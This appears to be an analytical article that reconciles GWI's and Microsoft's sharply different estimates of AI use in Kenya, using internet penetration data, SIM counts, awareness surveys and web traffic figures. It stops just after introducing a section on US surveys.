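Microsoft's September report covers the second quarter of 2026. The share of working-age people using AI rose to 18.8% worldwide, and from 15.4% to 16.2% in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries), according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The news report says the share rose in almost every economy, but does not list Kenya's. If Kenya's share grew at the same relative pace as the Global South's, it would have risen from 8.7% to about 9.2%. Kenya's share has been growing a little more slowly than that group's, so 9% may be a better guess.

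### Who has an estimate of their own

Kenya's figure at least starts from Kenyan data, unlike the figures for most countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Misra and colleagues estimate a country separately only if it has at least 2 million people and Microsoft has enough data on it. They pool the remaining countries by region and give every country in a group the same figure. Of the 147 economies, 111 have their own estimate, but only 12 of the 41 in sub-Saharan Africa do: Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon, the Gambia, Kenya, Lesotho, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

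Nigeria's absence is surprising because it has a far larger population than any of the 12. The reason must be a lack of usable data, although Microsoft evidently has enough data for the Gambia and Lesotho. The 10.1% that news stories quote for Nigeria is an average for a group of 12 countries, mostly in West Africa, that also includes Ghana, Mali and Niger.

Similarly, the 7.6% given for Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda is an average that also covers Burundi, Eritrea, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. Uganda's real share could be higher than Kenya's without changing Microsoft's table, if lower shares in South Sudan and Somalia pulled the average down.

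This weakens the favourable comparisons in the Kenyan press. Citizen Digital reported that Kenya led East Africa in the second half of 2025, comparing its 8.1% with figures for seven other countries. The figure for five of them was the same East African average, 6.8%, and the figure for the Democratic Republic of the Congo was a Central African average. Of the seven, only Rwanda, at 6.3%, had its own estimate. The five countries that Kenya tied with in the first quarter of 2026 also shared a single pooled figure.

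Even Kenya's own estimate may include data from elsewhere. If few Kenyans share their data with Microsoft, it mixes the global average into the estimate. If Kenya's mobile traffic is far above its region's, Microsoft uses the regional traffic ratio instead of Kenya's.

### Reasons for trusting the measure, and for doubting it

Misra and colleagues admit that the measure is "inherently biased toward desktop platforms and the Microsoft user demographic". They suggest that future versions could add data from companies that track phone apps or web traffic, such as Sensor Tower and Similarweb. Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The researchers still defend the measure, mostly by comparing it with other data.

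They point out that their five highest-ranked countries all make the top 20 in several indices of AI development. This is weak support because those indices measure things like government readiness and research strength, which a country can have without many people using chatbots. The indices also tend to leave out poor countries. Stanford University's, for example, covers only 36 countries.

The paper's comparison with Google searches for "ChatGPT" is more relevant to Kenya, because it concerns developing countries. The paper names five where search interest is exceptionally high (Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama) and takes this as a sign that the telemetry is credible. But for Sri Lanka, at least, the search data and the telemetry disagree. The paper's table puts Sri Lanka's AI User Share at 6.2%, lower than Kenya's. As a share of internet users it is 12%, against an average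 of about 20% across most of the countries with individual estimates.

AI User Share also rises closely with national income. The rank correlation is 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical. Misra and colleagues present this as a finding about the spread of AI, and much of it probably is, but some of the correlation comes from how the measure is calculated. Richer countries have more computers per person and so get a higher device factor, which would produce a correlation even if computer users everywhere were equally likely to use AI.

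The paper's best evidence concerns changes over time. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular chatbot in January 2025, Microsoft's figure for China rose from 8% to 20%, while its US figure stayed at about 25%. The telemetry clearly picks up a real surge in use, but this doesn't show that the estimated levels of use are right, particularly in a country where most of the estimate comes from a traffic ratio.

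China also provides a rough check on the level of Microsoft's estimates. A share of 20% came to about 195 million people, so Microsoft's 16.3% for China in the second half of 2025 is about 160 million. CNNIC's figure for December 2025 was about 600 million. That figure includes people outside the 15 to 64 age range, but they cannot explain most of a nearly fourfold difference.

One likely cause is the list of tools, which AIport notes lacks Doubao, a Chinese chatbot with a reported 100 million users a day. The missing tools should matter less in Kenya, since the list includes ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek is two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. AIport also calls Microsoft's telemetry a "weak proxy" in regions where the company's software no longer dominates, a criticism that applies to smartphone users in Kenya as well as China.

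TechCentral told its readers that Microsoft's numbers were modelled estimates, not a precise headcount. Economists who use them tend to need only a rough ranking of countries, so errors in the percentages matter less. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), a study of how exposed national economies are to AI, uses Microsoft's estimates for 106 countries alongside Anthropic's data on Claude and OpenAI's data on ChatGPT.

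## Why do the two figures differ so much?

The 97.5% is 11.2 times as large as the 8.7%. Part of the gap arises because GWI's figure covers internet users, while Microsoft's covers everyone of working age. This difference accounts for a factor of 2.8 with the internet statistics Microsoft uses, but about 2 or less with statistics that match the age groups better. That leaves a factor of roughly 5 to 8. AI built into other software explains some of it, and errors in one or both measurements must explain the rest.

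### Putting both figures on one denominator

Misra and colleagues put AI use in Kenya in the first half of 2025 at 7.83% of the working-age population and 21.65% of the "connected population", meaning people with internet access. They calculated the second figure using the ITU's data on internet penetration. Dividing 7.83 by 21.65 gives 0.362, so they took about 36% of Kenyans to be online.

If nobody who is offline uses AI, that number is enough to convert each headline figure to the other's denominator:

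- 97.5% of online adults × 0.362 = 35% of all adults, against Microsoft's 8.7%
- 8.7% of working-age Kenyans ÷ 0.362 = 24% of those online, against GWI's 97.5%

The 97.5% figure is 11.2 times the 8.7% figure. The different denominators account for a factor of 2.8, and both comparisons leave a factor of about 4 for everything else.

Splitting the gap in percentage points instead would give two different answers for how much of it the denominator explains. Going from 97.5% down to 35% covers 70% of the distance between the headline figures, but making the same correction in the other direction, from 8.7% up to 24%, covers only 17%.

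However, the 36% is a share of all Kenyans, including children, while both AI figures describe working-age people (GWI's Kenyan respondents are 16 to 64). Few Kenyan children go online, so the share of working-age people who are online must be well above 36%, and the difference in denominators must explain less than a 2.8-fold gap.

### How many Kenyans are online?

The *Analytical Report on ICT Based on the 2023/24 Kenya Housing Survey* (Communications Authority of Kenya and Kenya National Bureau of Statistics, 2025) provides the most solid evidence. Interviewers collected data from more than 25,000 households across all 47 counties between March and May 2024. In those households, 35.0% of people aged 3 and over used the internet.

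Lane (2025), in *Digital Divide in Kenya*, a message to a Kenyan mailing list on technology policy, noted that the survey's percentages would look better for people aged 15 and above. The published breakdown by age makes it possible to check by how much:

| Age | Share using the internet |
|---|---|
| 5–9 | 8.9% |
| 10–14 | 11.5% |
| 15–24 | 46.6% |
| 25–34 | 59.3% |
| 35–44 | 47.1% |
| 45–54 | 40.4% |
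| 55–64 | 31.2% |
| 65–74 | 16.5% |

DataReportal lists each age group's share of the population. Weighting the five working-age groups by those shares gives a figure of 48% for Kenyans aged 15 to 64. Weighting all age groups the same way reproduces the survey's overall 35.0%, so the weighting is probably about right.

If 48% of working-age Kenyans are online, GWI's 97.5% of internet users equals 47% of all working-age Kenyans, and Microsoft's 8.7% of working-age Kenyans equals 18% of those online. The two figures differ by a factor of about 11. The different denominators account for a factor of 2.1, which leaves a factor of 5.4 to explain.

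Other estimates of internet penetration give other answers. The table repeats the calculation for each of them.

| Estimate | Group | Share online | Factor from the denominator | Factor left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Misra and colleagues | Everyone | 36% | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| ITU, 2024 | Everyone | 35.0% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Household survey, spring 2024 | Aged 3 and over | 35.0% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
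| Household survey, working age only | Aged 15–64 | 48% | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| DataReportal, January 2025 | Everyone | 48.0% | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| DataReportal, converted to working age | Aged 15–64 | 71% | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| GWI, 2024 | Aged 16–64 | 69% | 1.4 | 7.7 |

The household survey and DataReportal both put internet use at 48%, but the match is a coincidence, because the survey's figure is for working-age people and DataReportal's is for the entire population. If DataReportal's 27.4 million users have the same age distribution as the internet users in the household survey, about 90% of them are of working age, which would mean that 71% of working-age Kenyans are online. This is close to GWI's 69%. The market research sources therefore put about 70% of working-age Kenyans online, compared with about half in the official survey.

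The ITU's figure does not independently confirm the household survey's. FRED's *Internet users for Kenya*, a copy of the ITU series on an American central bank's website, gives 34.98% for 2024, practically the same as the survey's 35.0%. The ITU also reviewed the survey report before publication. Its values for earlier years look interpolated, because each one from 2021 to 2024 is 9.06% higher than the one before, and real internet use is unlikely to grow at exactly the same rate four years running.

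DataReportal's figure seems no more recent. DataReportal reports that the number of Kenyan internet users grew by 2.0% during 2024, the same rate as the population, leaving the share of Kenyans online unchanged. This would happen if it had applied an older percentage to a new population total.

The definitions probably matter too. The household survey counted only people who use the internet, on their own device or someone else's, while GWI also counts smartphone owners.

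The official figure is also out of date, since the interviews took place almost two years before the quarter that Microsoft's 8.7% describes. If internet use kept growing by 9% a year, about 56% of working-age Kenyans were online by early 2026. The difference in denominators would then explain a factor of 1.8, leaving a factor of 6.3 to explain. The official survey still seems a better starting point than the market research estimates because it used face-to-face interviews in every county, so the most reasonable estimate is that the denominator accounts for a factor of about 2.

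Even in the best-connected parts of the country, many people don't use the internet. According to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Urban-Rural Digital Divide Hinders ICT Uptake, Joint CA and KNBS Survey Shows*, 64.7% of people in Nairobi used the internet, compared with 9.1% in West Pokot, a county in the north-west. If 97.5% of internet users in each place used AI, they would make up only 63% of people in Nairobi and 9% in West Pokot.

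### Why SIM cards are a poor guide

SIM card counts make Kenya look far more connected than any survey does. Khusoko (2026), citing Communications Authority statistics, reports 78.4 million mobile subscriptions in December 2025, equal to 149.5% of the population. Anyone who mistook that for internet penetration would conclude that every Kenyan was online, and so that the two reports' different denominators could not account for the gap between their AI figures.

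The number is so high because many people have several SIM cards, such as one for work and one for private use. Tech-ish (2026), a technology website, adds that new subscriptions now largely come from people switching or adding SIM cards, not from people coming online for the first time. In the household survey, only 53.7% of Kenyans aged 3 and over, or roughly 28 million people, owned a mobile phone. The Authority's count is equivalent to more than two SIM cards per phone owner.

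A SIM card doesn't always provide internet access either. DataReportal notes that 94.7% of Kenya's mobile connections use 3G, 4G or 5G networks, but that some of these are on plans that cover only calls and text messages.

Subscription counts also miss people. In the household survey, 11.3% of Kenyans used a mobile phone without owning one, usually by borrowing from a relative or friend. This error is much smaller than the double counting, but it means that dividing the number of SIM cards by an average number per person would not give the number of users.

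Even percentages based on SIM counts are hard to compare. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, counted 68.8 million connections at the start of 2025, which DataReportal equates to 121% of the population. The Authority's figure of 149.5% is higher partly because it implies a population of about 52.4 million, while DataReportal used 57.0 million.

### What makes up the rest

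GWI's 2025 figure for ChatGPT use, 42.1% of Kenyans online, helps separate differences in definition from errors in measurement. Microsoft's 7.83% covers roughly the same period and counts ChatGPT along with 18 other tools, but it is a share of all working-age Kenyans. If 48% of them were online, that is 16.3% of working-age internet users, still well below GWI's 42.1%.

GWI found 2.6 times as many users of one chatbot as Microsoft found for 19 tools combined. AI summaries in search results cannot explain this gap, because neither figure includes them. The factor would be 1.9 using the 36% from Misra and colleagues, and 3.7 using GWI's 69%. The true gap is probably larger, because some Kenyans use only Gemini or another chatbot.

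This comparison makes it possible to go from one headline figure to the other in four steps:

| Step | From | To | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI tool to ChatGPT only (GWI) | 97.5% | 42.1% | 2.3 |
| GWI's ChatGPT users to Microsoft's users of 19 tools, among people online | 42.1% | 16.3% | 2.6 |
| People online to everyone of working age | 16.3% | 7.83% | 2.1 |
| Growth in Microsoft's estimate by early 2026 | 7.83% | 8.7% | 0.9 |

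To get 11.2, multiply the first three factors and divide by 1.11 for the growth in the last step.

Embedded AI accounts for only part of the factor of 2.3 in the first row, which also includes people who used a different chatbot and people who took up ChatGPT between the two GWI surveys. So the explanation that headlines most readily suggest, that GWI counts more kinds of AI, can account for only some of the gap. If embedded AI explained everything the denominator does not, only 18% of online Kenyans would use chatbots, and nearly 80% would use AI solely inside other products. But GWI found that more than twice that 18% had already used ChatGPT in 2025.

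The 2.6 in the second row must come from errors, and there are three main candidates.

An unrepresentative panel could explain much of the difference. If half of Kenya's internet users resembled GWI's respondents and 10% of the other half used ChatGPT, the true share would be 26%, and the reported 42.1% would be 1.6 times as high. The same problem matters less for the 97.5% figure, which would be only 1.2 times the true figure even if that were 79%.

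Over-reporting probably explains little of the difference. If 5% of people who had not used ChatGPT wrongly said they had, a true share of 39% would appear as 42.1%, less than 1.1 times as high.

Estimates of the phone use that Microsoft misses have the widest range. In the household survey's breakdown by age, about 16% of working-age Kenyans used a computer (a desktop, laptop or tablet), while 48% used the internet. So at least about two-thirds of working-age internet users did not use a computer. The Communications Authority's later audience data, as reported by Khusoko, suggest that the true share is above nine-tenths. Microsoft can only infer how many of these people use AI.

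The 16% figure gives some support to Microsoft's method, which uses a device factor of at least 0.1 for Kenya. A factor of 0.1 or 0.15 may be about right, though it looks high for a country with so few computers. Kenyans share computers in schools, offices and cybercafés, so there can be far more computer users than computers.

The estimate for phones is much less certain. In the rough reconstruction of Microsoft's calculation, people who use AI only on a phone make up about 6.5 of the 8.7 percentage points. If their share were twice as large, the total would be 15%. If it were four times as large, as equal use of AI among phone and computer users would suggest, the total would be 28%, or 3.2 times Microsoft's figure. That is more than enough to explain the second row without any error by GWI. Equally, the phone estimate could be about right and GWI's panel badly skewed.

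Some of these causes would be easier to measure than others. GWI could probably estimate the effect of embedded AI from answers it already holds, if respondents picked tools from a list. Companies that track phone apps could supply the missing data on ChatGPT and Gemini, although these would not include chatbot use in a phone's browser. Checking the panel would take a survey of a random sample of Kenyans, most easily done by adding a question about AI to the next official household survey. Over-reporting is the hardest to measure, because researchers would have to compare people's answers with records from their phones to find sincere mistakes.

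### The same comparison in other countries

If something specific to Kenya caused the gap, the two sources should agree on other countries. The next table compares GWI's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 with Microsoft's for the second half of that year. GWI's figures for South Africa and Egypt come from Capital FM, and the others come from Kemp. The share of people online is implied by the two percentages that Misra and colleagues give for each country. It covers the whole population, so it understates the share of working-age people who are online, especially in countries with many children.

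| | GWI: share of online adults | Microsoft: share of working-age people | Ratio | Share online | Microsoft's figure as a share of those online | Ratio left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 94.2% | 64.0% | 1.5 | 100% | 64% | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 62.8% | 38.9% | 1.6 | 97% | 40% | 1.6 |
| United States | 71.5% | 28.3% | 2.5 | 94% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Japan | Under 50% | 19.1% | Under 2.6 | 88% | 22% | Under 2.3 |
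| South Africa | 89.9% | 21.1% | 4.3 | 77% | 28% | 3.3 |
| China | 86.4% | 16.3% | 5.3 | 92% | 18% | 4.9 |
| Egypt | 93.4% | 13.4% | 7.0 | 73% | 18% | 5.1 |
| Indonesia | 93.6% | 12.7% | 7.4 | 74% | 17% | 5.4 |
| Kenya | 97.5% | 8.1% | 12.0 | 36% | 22% | 4.4 |

Nigeria is missing because Microsoft has only a regional average for it.

Kenya has by far the largest raw ratio, largely because few of its people are online. When both figures cover only people who are online, Kenya's ratio is 4.4, lower than in China, Egypt and Indonesia. Using the better figure of 48% online would raise it to 5.8, but a similar correction would also raise the ratios for Egypt and Indonesia. Kenya stands out only when the ratios are based on market research estimates of internet use. With GWI's own figures for the share of people online, the ratio is 8.3 in Kenya and 6.2 in Indonesia.

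Estimates of the share of people online differ unusually widely for Kenya, where DataReportal's 48.0% is a third higher than the 36%. For South Africa, Reframed quotes DataReportal's figure of 79.6%, which is close to the 77% in the table.

The two sources are fairly close in the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The remaining ratios of 1.5 and 1.6 are about what the different definitions alone would produce, since Kemp's worldwide total for any form of AI is 1.7 times the total for standalone tools. The 1.7 is rough, and the match could be partly coincidence. Still, GWI and Microsoft could both be roughly right where nearly everyone is online and computers are common.

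The two rankings tend to be reversed, except for the United Arab Emirates, which is first in Microsoft's list and second in GWI's. Among the remaining eight countries, GWI's top three are Kenya, Indonesia and Egypt, in that order. Microsoft's bottom three are the same countries in reverse order, with Kenya last. The United Kingdom is first of the eight for Microsoft and next to last for GWI.

Different denominators explain some of the reversal. Multiplying GWI's figures by the share of people online lowers Kenya's from 97.5% to 35%, the lowest of the nine countries except possibly Japan, whose exact figure Kemp does not give. Both sources then put Kenya at or near the bottom. But the conversion does little to reconcile the figures for Indonesia. GWI's figure there is still 69% of all adults, slightly higher than the 67% for the United States, while Microsoft's figure for the United States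 is more than twice Indonesia's.

GWI's figures also tend to be lower in richer countries, while Microsoft's tend to be higher. In the nine countries here, the rank correlation with GDP per person is −0.63 for GWI's figures and 0.87 for Microsoft's, close to the 0.83 that Misra and colleagues found across all their countries. Internet access explains part of the positive correlation, because people in richer countries are more likely to be online. Among internet users only, the correlation for Microsoft's figures falls to 0.62. Nine countries are too few for precise estimates, but the difference in sign is clear.

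### Real enthusiasm, or errors that grow with poverty?

GWI's pattern could be real, because where few people are online, internet users tend to be the people most likely to try AI. In Kenya's household survey, 92.3% of people with higher education used the internet, compared with 17.2% of those who had completed only primary or junior secondary school. City dwellers were about a third of the people in the survey but half of the internet users. In Britain, nearly everyone is online, including retired people with little interest in chatbots.

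Misra and colleagues found some support for this in Microsoft's data. They looked at the 15 economies with the lowest internet penetration (27% to 61%) among the 111 that have their own estimates. On average, 9% of working-age people in these 15 economies used AI, compared with 17% across all 111. But among people online, the average was 23%, slightly higher than the 20% in the other economies. They concluded that the main obstacle to AI use in such countries is internet access, not a lack of interest.

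The lead of three percentage points may disappear after a correction for age. Misra and colleagues divided a share of people aged 15 to 64 by internet penetration in the whole population, which inflates the result in a young country. Using the household survey's figure of 48% internet penetration among working-age people lowers Kenya's result from 21.65% to 16.3%. If the 15 economies as a group needed the same correction, their average would fall from 23% to about 17%. The other economies' 20% would also fall, but by less, because most of them have fewer children and more of their children are online.

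Their table also shows how sensitive this calculation is to internet statistics. It puts AI use at 66% of the connected population in Uganda and 55% in Burundi, compared with 59% in the United Arab Emirates. Uganda's figure is a regional average for AI use divided by an internet penetration rate below 10%. Neither country is among the 15 economies, but any error in a country's internet statistics affects its figure for AI use among the connected population in the same way.

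Enthusiasm can explain why Kenya ranks high in GWI's survey, but not why Microsoft's figure is so much lower, since a keen Kenyan student with a laptop should be counted in both. Microsoft's data imply that 22% of internet users in Kenya (17% with the correction for age) used AI in late 2025. The 22% is the same share as in Japan, but GWI found that Kenyans online were about twice as likely as the Japanese to use AI, if not more. Embedded AI could explain this discrepancy only if Kenyans were far more likely than the Japanese to use it, or to notice that they had used it.

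Errors that grow as internet penetration falls would produce such a gap. When fewer people are online, it is harder to recruit a panel of typical internet users, which probably pushes GWI's figure up. Countries with low internet penetration also tend to have few computers, so Microsoft observes a smaller and less typical part of the population, which could easily push its figure down. In the table, the remaining ratio is below 2.5 in all four rich countries and above 3 in the other five.

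China doesn't fit the pattern well. Its ratio is 4.9 even though 92% of its people are online, but gaps in Microsoft's Chinese data probably explain much of that. Kenya doesn't fit perfectly either, since its ratio is slightly smaller than those of Egypt and Indonesia, where the share of people online is twice as high. This suggests that the errors depend less on how many people are online than on whether they go online by phone. If so, Microsoft's figure would not get much more accurate as more Kenyans got online, unless they also got computers.

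Enthusiasm and error may both contribute to the gap. Well-educated young Kenyans are probably keener on AI than the average British internet user, but the evidence for unusual enthusiasm comes mostly from GWI's panel, which is likely to exaggerate it. Errors explain the pattern across countries better, and there must be some error because the two sources' figures differ even when only chatbots are counted.

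## What do other surveys and usage data say about Kenya?

In a face-to-face survey of the whole population in early 2025, about half of Kenyan adults said they had heard nothing at all about AI. The survey asked about awareness, not use. The other evidence is narrower and includes a phone survey on awareness, GWI's own figure for ChatGPT, and estimates of visits to AI websites. Most of it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly everyone online in Kenya uses AI, but there are also signs that 8.7% is too low.

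### Surveys that include people who are offline

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed nationally representative samples averaging about 1,200 adults per country between 8 January and 26 April 2025. The interviews in Kenya were face to face, so people without a phone or an internet connection could take part.

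The question began with a short definition of AI, with recognising speech or pictures as examples of what it does. People then said whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing about it. In Kenya, 12% had heard a lot, 36% a little and 49% nothing, and 4% did not answer.

No other country had a larger share of people who had heard nothing, or a smaller share who had heard a lot. India's 14% for "a lot" is too close to Kenya's 12% to rank the two with samples of this size, but Kenya was clearly near the bottom. The table compares Pew's results with those of the other two sources for six countries. Microsoft's figures are for the second half of 2025, and GWI's are for the last quarter of that year.

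| | Pew: heard a lot | Pew: heard a little | Pew: heard nothing | Microsoft: share of working-age people using AI | GWI: share of online adults using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 36% | 11% | 19.1% | Under 50% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 5% | 28.3% | 71.5% |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 49% | 10% | 38.9% | 62.8% |
| South Africa | 30% | 31% | 34% | 21.1% | 89.9% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 36% | 43% | 12.7% | 93.6% |
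| Kenya | 12% | 36% | 49% | 8.1% | 97.5% |

GWI's order is the reverse of Pew's, except that the United States and the United Kingdom swap places. Microsoft's order is closer to Pew's, with Japan the main exception. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between GDP per person and having heard a lot about AI was 0.81. Microsoft's estimates have a similarly strong positive correlation with income, while GWI's tend to fall as income rises. Some of this difference is expected because Pew and Microsoft include people who are offline and GWI does not.

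### What awareness can rule out

People who have never heard of AI can't knowingly use it, so at most 48% of Kenyan adults could have knowingly used it in early 2025, or about 52% if everyone who did not answer had heard of it. Someone who has heard nothing about AI may still read an AI summary above her search results, and a visit to ChatGPT would still show up in Microsoft's data. But she is unlikely to tell a survey company that she uses AI.

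That is enough to reject any claim that 97.5% of Kenyans use AI. GWI's claim about online adults is harder to test, because the test depends on how many people are online. If 48% of working-age Kenyans use the internet, as the official household survey suggests, GWI's AI users would make up 47% of the working-age population. That is just below the share of people in Pew's survey who had heard of AI, so GWI's claim could be true only if nearly everyone who had heard of AI was online and using it every month.

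Some offline adults must have heard of AI on the radio or from friends. If, for example, a quarter of them had, they would account for 13 of the 48 percentage points, leaving 35 for internet users. Then only 73% of internet users would have heard of AI, let alone used it.

GWI's own estimate of internet use widens the gap with Pew's survey. If 69% of Kenyans aged 16 to 64 are online and 97.5% of those used AI, then 67% of the age group used it, which is 19 points above the share of adults who had heard of AI. Awareness surely grew between Pew's interviews and GWI's survey at the end of the year, but 19 points would be a lot in that time. There is a similar gap in Indonesia, where GWI's figures imply that 79% of people aged 16 to 64 used AI, but only 54% of adults had heard of it a few months earlier. Pew also interviewed people over 64, who tend to know less about AI, but there are too few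 of them in either country to explain the difference.

Pew's result is a much weaker test of Microsoft's figure. Microsoft's estimate of 7.8% for the first half of 2025 would mean that about one in six Kenyans who had heard of AI used one of the 19 tools it covers. The true share could have been three times as high without conflicting with Pew's data.

Pew next asked Kenyans how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and only 10% gave no answer. So at least 39% of adults expressed a feeling about AI right after saying they had heard nothing about it. Their answers may still have meant something, since they had just heard a definition. But they readily answered a question about a technology they barely knew, and a similar readiness could lead some respondents in any survey of AI use to say they use AI when they don't.

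In a nationally representative telephone survey by GeoPoll, a survey company, 32% of Kenyans were aware of AI, an even smaller share than Pew found. Telephone surveys miss people without phones, who are probably less likely to have heard of AI, so we would expect GeoPoll's figure to be higher than Pew's. Pew's wording may explain part of the difference, since people can easily say they have heard "a little" about something an interviewer has just described. Timing could matter too, because awareness of AI has been changing quickly.

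Figures from Nigeria show that a reported percentage can be far from the share of the whole population. Condia, a news site, reported from an Ipsos survey for Google that 93% of Nigerians use AI to learn or to understand complex topics. But 32% of Nigerian adults told Pew in early 2025 that they had heard nothing about AI, so the 93% can hardly describe Nigerians in general.

### Surveys of Kenyans who are online

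GWI's figure of 42.1% for ChatGPT, published in July 2025, is easier to reconcile with Pew's results than the 97.5% is. It equals 20% of the working-age population if 48% of working-age Kenyans are online, or 29% using GWI's 69%. Both results are below Pew's ceiling of 48% but above the 12% who had heard a lot about AI, so many monthly ChatGPT users would have to be people who had heard only a little. That is possible, because a student who uses ChatGPT for homework may not feel that she has heard a lot about AI.

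News coverage described the ranking less precisely. The Citizen's *Kenya ranked the world's top user of ChatGPT* said the country had beaten the United States, Japan and China. Kenya led in the share of internet users who use ChatGPT. GWI's sample represents about 22 million Kenyans, so its 42.1% figure equals about 9 million users, far fewer than in the largest countries.

The Reuters Institute's annual news survey is a second source on online Kenyans, though it covers a similar group. Its Kenyan respondents are mainly English speakers aged 18 to 50, and the institute says they are richer, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across all the countries surveyed, with much of the growth in parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its text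 gives no percentage for Kenya, but The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that both use of chatbots for news and trust in them are comparatively high there.

This gives some support to GWI's finding that online Kenyans are keen on AI, though not fully independent support, because both surveys reach mostly educated English speakers. Getting news is just one use of a chatbot, so even an exact figure for news use would be a minimum for overall chatbot use in that group.

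Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys public opinion across Africa, has data on how often people go online, which is relevant to the 97.5% figure. Between September and November 2024, it phoned 1,200 adults in each of seven countries, including Kenya, all of whom had mobile phones and used the internet. On average across the seven countries, 84% went online every day or a few times a week, according to Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026).

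If that average holds for Kenya, 16% of internet users go online less often. Even if every frequent user had used AI in the past month, GWI's 97.5% would require more than four in five infrequent users to have done the same. So high a rate seems unlikely among people who go online once a week or less, although they can come across AI summaries. It is more likely that GWI's panel contains few such people. Internet habits may have changed in the year between the two surveys, but the change would have to be large to reconcile their figures.

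Afrobarometer's standard surveys would measure AI use better than GWI's. Afrobarometer interviews nationally representative samples in person in about 40 African countries, in the language each respondent chooses, while GWI surveys Kenyans only in English.

### Traffic to AI websites

Researchers can also estimate AI use by counting visits to the websites of AI tools. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank working paper, does this for 60 tools with data from Semrush, which estimates web traffic from browsing panels, tracking codes and server logs. The paper then divides the number of ChatGPT users by the number of internet users.

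In April 2025, ChatGPT users amounted to 24% of internet users in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. GWI's 42.1% for Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, is about nine times the figure for that group.

An average for a group of countries does not give Kenya's own share, and a large country such as India strongly affects the average. But the paper's figures on visits show how exceptional Kenya would have to be for its share to reach 42.1%. In lower-middle-income countries, each ChatGPT user made 8.2 visits a month on average. If 42.1% of Kenya's internet users visited that often, the country would have had 3.5 visits per internet user a month, compared with averages of 0.38 in lower-middle-income countries and 1.95 in high-income ones. Only a few small, rich economies, such as Singapore and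 Luxembourg, had more than four.

Semrush certainly misses some use. Liu and colleagues list mobile apps among the gaps in web traffic data, which matters in Kenya, where nearly all internet users have smartphones. Worldwide figures give a rough idea of how much is missed. Semrush counted 555 million ChatGPT users in April 2025, while Kemp's calculation from OpenAI's user numbers gave about 1.15 billion roughly a year later. Some of that difference is growth, so Semrush probably captured at least half of the users in 2025. Doubling the 4.7% gives 9.4%, still far below 42.1%. The undercount could be greater in countries where most people use phones, but it would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap between 4.7% and 42.1%.

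Misra and colleagues object that the World Bank's approach leaves out the roughly one-third of the world's population without reliable internet access. Multiplying by the share of people online corrects for this. If 4.7% of working-age Kenyans online used ChatGPT, and 48% were online, that would be 2.3% of the working-age population, less than a third of Microsoft's 7.8%. Microsoft also counts 18 other tools, but they probably explain only a small part of the gap, because ChatGPT received 77% of the visits to the 60 tools in the World Bank's data. Either Kenya is well above the average for its income group, or Semrush misses even more phone use than Microsoft does.

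Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes an index that compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index can't show what percentage of people use Claude, because one heavy user can add as much to it as many light users.

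In the same data, Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tended to score 0.7% higher on the index. GDP per person is about $2,200 in Kenya and $86,000 in the United States, or 39 times as much. Raising 39 to the power of 0.7 gives 13, so one would expect the average working-age Kenyan to use Claude roughly a thirteenth as much as the average working-age American. Kenya's actual use could be well above or below that. But in both Anthropic's and the World Bank's data, use generally rises with income, which is the opposite of the pattern in GWI's data. Both sources measure what people do instead of asking them.

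### Where each result falls

The next table converts GWI's 97.5% and Microsoft's 8.7% to the same denominator as each of the other results, assuming that 48% of working-age Kenyans are online.

| Result | Share of whom | What counts | Figure | GWI's 97.5% on this denominator | Microsoft's 8.7% on this denominator | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, early 2025 | All adults | Having heard at least a little about AI | 48% | 47% | 8.7% | GWI |
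| Pew, early 2025 | All adults | Having heard a lot about AI | 12% | 47% | 8.7% | Microsoft |
| GeoPoll | Everyone reachable by phone | Being aware of AI | 32% | 47% | 8.7% | GWI |
| GWI, mid-2025 | Online adults | Using ChatGPT in the past month | 42.1% | 97.5% | 18% | Microsoft |
| Liu and colleagues, April 2025 | Internet users in lower-middle-income countries | Visiting ChatGPT in the month | 4.7% | 97.5% | 18% | Microsoft |

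The two results nearer to GWI's 97.5% give it little support because they measure awareness of AI, and many people who have heard of AI do not use it. Awareness only sets an upper limit on use. GeoPoll's 32% is below the 47% that GWI's figure implies, so GWI's figure would be impossible if both covered the same people and months.

Both results on actual use are closer to Microsoft's figure than to GWI's, but they cover only ChatGPT, so they cannot show how many online Kenyans use AI in GWI's wider sense. They are better evidence about chatbot use, for which estimates still vary widely.

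### A check on both sources from the United States

Misra and colleagues note that few surveys outside the United States measure chatbot use across a whole population. The American surveys can at least show how GWI's and Microsoft's methods perform in a country where computers are common.

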